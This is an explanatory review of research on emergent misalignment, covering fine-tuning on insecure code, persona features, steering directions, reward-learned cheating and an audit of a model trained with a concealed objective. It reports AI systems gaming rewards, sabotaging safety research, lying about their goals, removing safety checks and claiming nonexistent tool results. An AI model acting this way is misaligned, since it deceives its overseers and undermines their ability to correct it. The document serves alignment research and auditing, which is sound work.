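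The group then varied the training data. When the model was trained on secure code, only 1 or 2% of its answers were misaligned, which Evans thinks could come from the model answering a little more randomly after training on so much code. When the user had asked for insecure code as examples for a computer security class, the effect mostly disappeared, so it seems to depend on the answers deceiving the user and not just on the code. The original insecure-code model also differed from one fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, since it still refused most such requests.

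This contrast doesn't appear in every model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on each version. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on the plain insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% of the time after training on the version for teaching. Evans suggests that weaker models may not recognise what is wrong with hiding a vulnerability from a novice.

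### Whether anyone expected it

The group found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave themselves low scores for alignment, so Betley asked them open-ended questions to check whether the scores were accurate.

In a 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says he knows of no theoretical argument that predicted the result. He also mentions "a little survey" in which the group asked people to predict the outcome without telling them it had been surprising, and the respondents didn't expect it. Evans doesn't give the number of respondents, their expertise or the wording of the questions, so the survey is only weak evidence of what experts believed.

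The model's answers were enough to refute the natural prediction. Research on its activations instead tests explanations of why that prediction failed. These explanations came after the result, but some imply things that nobody had checked.

### A change of character

In Evans's explanation, the assistant is a character that the model plays. A helpful character would hardly ever give sabotaged code to a novice. Fine-tuning has to make such answers more likely, and it can do so by making the character more malicious. But a character who is malicious only when writing code would fit the examples equally well. Evans thinks training favours general malice because text written by people contains many thoroughly bad characters and hardly any whose malice is so narrow. The fine-tuning data also contain no good answers on other subjects, so training doesn't penalise the model for becoming malicious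 in general.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that before fine-tuning a generally malicious character has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and one who is malicious only about code has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Both write insecure code 90% of the time, while the helpful character does so 1% of the time. After three insecure examples, Bayes' rule gives the generally malicious character a probability of 98.9% and the one malicious only about code 1.0%. Further insecure examples don't change their ratio of 100 to 1, because both characters are equally likely to write insecure code.

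If the generally malicious character gives a good answer on other subjects 10% of the time and the narrow one 99%, three good answers reduce the ratio of the first character's probability to the second's from 100 to about 0.1. Real training isn't exact Bayesian updating, and GPT-4o's mixture of good and bad answers shows that the change of character was far from complete.

A later experiment by Evans and colleagues fits this reasoning. They fine-tuned a model on recipes that were normal, except that those with fish or seafood also included something poisonous. When someone asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but if the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The normal recipes had confined the misalignment to topics connected with the sea, but on those topics it still extended well beyond recipes. The context determines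 which behaviour appears, which is consistent with shard theory.

The explanation also implies that harmless data could produce a malicious model if it pointed to a malicious person. Evans's group tested this with 90 facts about Adolf Hitler's life and tastes, such as his favourite composer, none of which identified him on its own. After fine-tuning on these facts, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, which the data didn't mention. The prediction came before the experiment, although Evans says the group adjusted the set-up somewhat to get the effect.

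### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters in GPT-4o's activations. They fine-tuned the model on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers didn't.

The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations for text like its pre-training data, which gave 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much more active each became after fine-tuning on bad answers, steered the model with each of the top 1,000, and chose the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding one of these ten produced misaligned answers in the original GPT-4o, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They limited steering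 strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

The researchers selected features for their effect under steering, so the effect itself is not surprising. The search didn't require the features to concern bad or sarcastic characters, so it is more informative that they did. The features came from an autoencoder trained without any of the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning probably strengthened existing features instead of creating new ones.

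The toxic persona feature also separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones. It became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although those models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Models gave misaligned answers only when about 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. The features reflect more than one persona. Obvious mistakes in the training data tended to strengthen features for sarcasm, while subtle ones strengthened a feature for understatement.

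Another explanation is that narrow fine-tuning weakens a model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on bad answers made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version. Evans's group found the same effect in models that had previously been trained only to predict text. Lost safety training can't explain these cases, though it may contribute in others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared how harmful models' answers were after narrow fine-tuning with how harmful they had been before any instruction training. The correlation across individual questions averaged only about 0.3.

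### Whether the models share a direction

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method. (This is Edward Turner, not the Turner who wrote about reward and shard theory.) As Wang and colleagues describe it, the group averaged a fine-tuned model's activations separately over misaligned and aligned answers, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made it misaligned, and removing it from models fine-tuned on other data made them more aligned. The directions they extracted from different models were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

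Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the similarity between directions from different fine-tuned models depends on the format of the data. They compared models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, insecure code and bad taste in things like music. They also rewrote the medical and taste data as code, keeping the content the same.

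| Model | Data for the two directions | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and bad taste | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and bad taste as code | −0.12 |

Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.3%. The test covered only one pair of models, but together with the table it overturns the claim that one direction mediates emergent misalignment whatever the training data. The claim still holds up well for models trained on data that look like advice or ordinary chat.

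Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training prompts. For each of 822 prompts, they measured how far the original model's activations were from their average on the training data. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and data, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance rose. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the best layer for each model, and both steps make the correlation look stronger. Still, the pattern appeared across many layers and was almost absent in the original models.

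Resemblance helps explain which questions get bad answers, but not why the answers are malicious rather than merely incompetent. It may therefore complement the persona explanation. Li and colleagues think it counts against that explanation, because models they simply told to be evil didn't show the same pattern. Correlations for those models averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models on the same prompts. But the results behind the −0.08 average ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in Olmo the two methods gave nearly the same correlation. An instruction to be evil also applies to every question, whereas fine-tuning could bring out a malicious character mainly in familiar contexts.

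### Easy and hard solutions

Evans's argument about characters is one reason to expect the general solution. Soligo, Turner and colleagues gave another in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). According to Zhang and colleagues, that paper compared the efficiency and stability of the general and narrow solutions and found the general one much easier to reach.

A solution is more efficient if it lowers the training loss more for the size of the change it makes to the model, and more stable if small disturbances raise its loss less. Suppose, as an invented example, that a general change of size 2 and a narrow change of size 6 both bring the loss down to 0.5. The general solution is more efficient. If random disturbances of equal size then raise the loss to 0.6 for the general solution and 0.9 for the narrow one, the general solution is also more stable. Weight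 decay favoured the Fourier algorithm over a memorised table because of a similar kind of efficiency.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training could reach a narrower solution if the size of the training steps followed a different schedule. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice under various schedules, looking for a run that had a lower training loss than another but behaved better on unrelated questions. The largest such difference shrank as they evaluated more answers, so they found no sign of a narrower solution. However, unlike the normal recipes in the seafood experiment, none of these schedules encouraged good behaviour elsewhere.

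Nadaf examined what the general solution consists of. He had the 14-billion-weight model read identical answers after two introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because the answers were the same, the difference in activations should reflect how the speaker was described. He did this in four subjects, including code, and the directions of these differences overlapped far more than random directions would.

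In another experiment, he removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the mechanism existed before fine-tuning, at least in one model. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the fault in its training data, so the experiment didn't produce a narrowly misaligned model.

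Nadaf also tested whether the loss was flat along the persona directions, which would let the model move along them with almost no increase in loss. He found that the loss curved upwards about seven times as steeply along them as along comparable random directions, so if the general solution is easy to reach, flatness is not the reason.

### Goal, style or speaker

Some evidence suggests that a persona feature represents a style. Several of the most effective features respond to sarcasm, and steering with the toxic persona feature makes GPT-4o write like a comically evil character. (Evans says that his group's published examples were chosen partly for being over the top.) But the toxic persona feature also changes what the model recommends, leading to more illegal suggestions without more factual errors. In Nadaf's model, the directions for a reckless speaker overlapped little with those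 for style (0.18, where 1 is complete overlap).

It is harder to argue that these features are goals. When asked about dinner guests, GPT-4o sometimes named Nazis and sometimes Gandhi and Martin Luther King, which doesn't look like the pursuit of one aim. This isn't conclusive, since Evans points out that an agent with bad aims could name harmless guests to hide them. But a mesa-objective requires a search that scores plans, and none of these experiments tested for one.

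The evidence better fits a third reading, in which the feature represents what kind of person is speaking. The toxic persona feature is active even when GPT-4o is only processing a villain's words in someone else's text, and a goal of the model's own shouldn't depend on whose words it is processing. The distinction between representing a speaker and having a goal resembles the one between belief and motive in the maze agent. On this reading, changing the feature would change which character the model continues, while other parts of the network would determine what that character says and wants.

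Researchers could test whether a feature represents style or malicious character by comparing texts by a courteous speaker who gives harmful advice with texts by a rude one who gives good advice. The feature should respond more to the rude speaker if it represents style, and more to the courteous one if it represents malicious character.

Qureshi, who conducted the 2026 interview, reports that Evans guesses most sophisticated agency in language models works through personas, with no separate agent underneath. He allows for one possible exception, a drive to get reward that isn't fully part of the assistant's character.

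### Misalignment from rewards

Most of these models learned from written examples of bad answers. Wang and colleagues also trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the answers it wrote were wrong, and it too became broadly misaligned. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so they think general misalignment may be easy to specify because the model already represents it. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes adopted what it called a "bad boy persona".

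Models can also learn to cheat when nobody intends it. Evans describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a Claude model on programming tasks, some of which had loopholes that let it score well without doing the work. The model learned to use the loopholes and became misaligned in ways unrelated to programming. When the researchers had it help with safety research on a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. When someone asked about its goals, it reasoned that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then replied that its goal was to be helpful and harmless.

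This sounds like the reward optimiser that Turner argued against in 2022, but the claim that the model has reward as a goal is untested. Exploiting a loophole doesn't meet Turner's definition, and a written statement about goals isn't evidence of the mechanism behind the behaviour. The model could be imitating a reward-seeking machine, much as other models imitate a villain. Testing the claim would require finding what produces the cheating and checking whether it depends on a representation of reward.

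Learning to cheat doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues examined a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main test for misalignment, but it was more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks that got in its way. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of cheating also scored 0%, yet its toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparable model that hadn't learned to cheat, so the feature may detect something the test misses.

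### An audit with a known answer

Nobody chose the character that emerged from the insecure code, so researchers have no independent record to check their label for a feature against. Marks and colleagues (2025) created a case in which the answer was known. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes how they trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Two of these beliefs were that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it is unsuitable, and lower scores to code that uses a particular feature of the programming language Kotlin. The model's hidden objective was to exploit these supposed biases. Further training taught it to conceal them, and teams of researchers then tried to discover what was wrong with it.

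Wang and colleagues report that some of the teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the problem and trace it to the training data. Tools that examine a model's internals can therefore help investigators find a behaviour they didn't already know about. The tools may not have been necessary, though, because a team with the training data might find the false beliefs by reading it. To measure what the tools add, one would have to give every team the same data and the same chance to question the model, but let only some teams examine its activations.

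*Diff Mining* recovered much of the answer from output scores, by looking for words whose scores fine-tuning had changed. It found "Kotlin" and "chocolate", among others, and "AI" ranked near the top, which pointed to the theme that all 52 beliefs share. This suggests that an auditor who can compare a model with an earlier version may not need to look at the model's activations, at least when the hidden objective produces such distinctive words.

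Wang and colleagues consider their own search for persona features easier than a realistic audit. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could produce it at will, and could compare the model before and after brief fine-tuning. The auditors of Marks and colleagues' model had to find the misbehaviour first. But Marks and colleagues had deliberately given the model its objective, so even a successful audit doesn't test predictions about which objectives training produces by accident.
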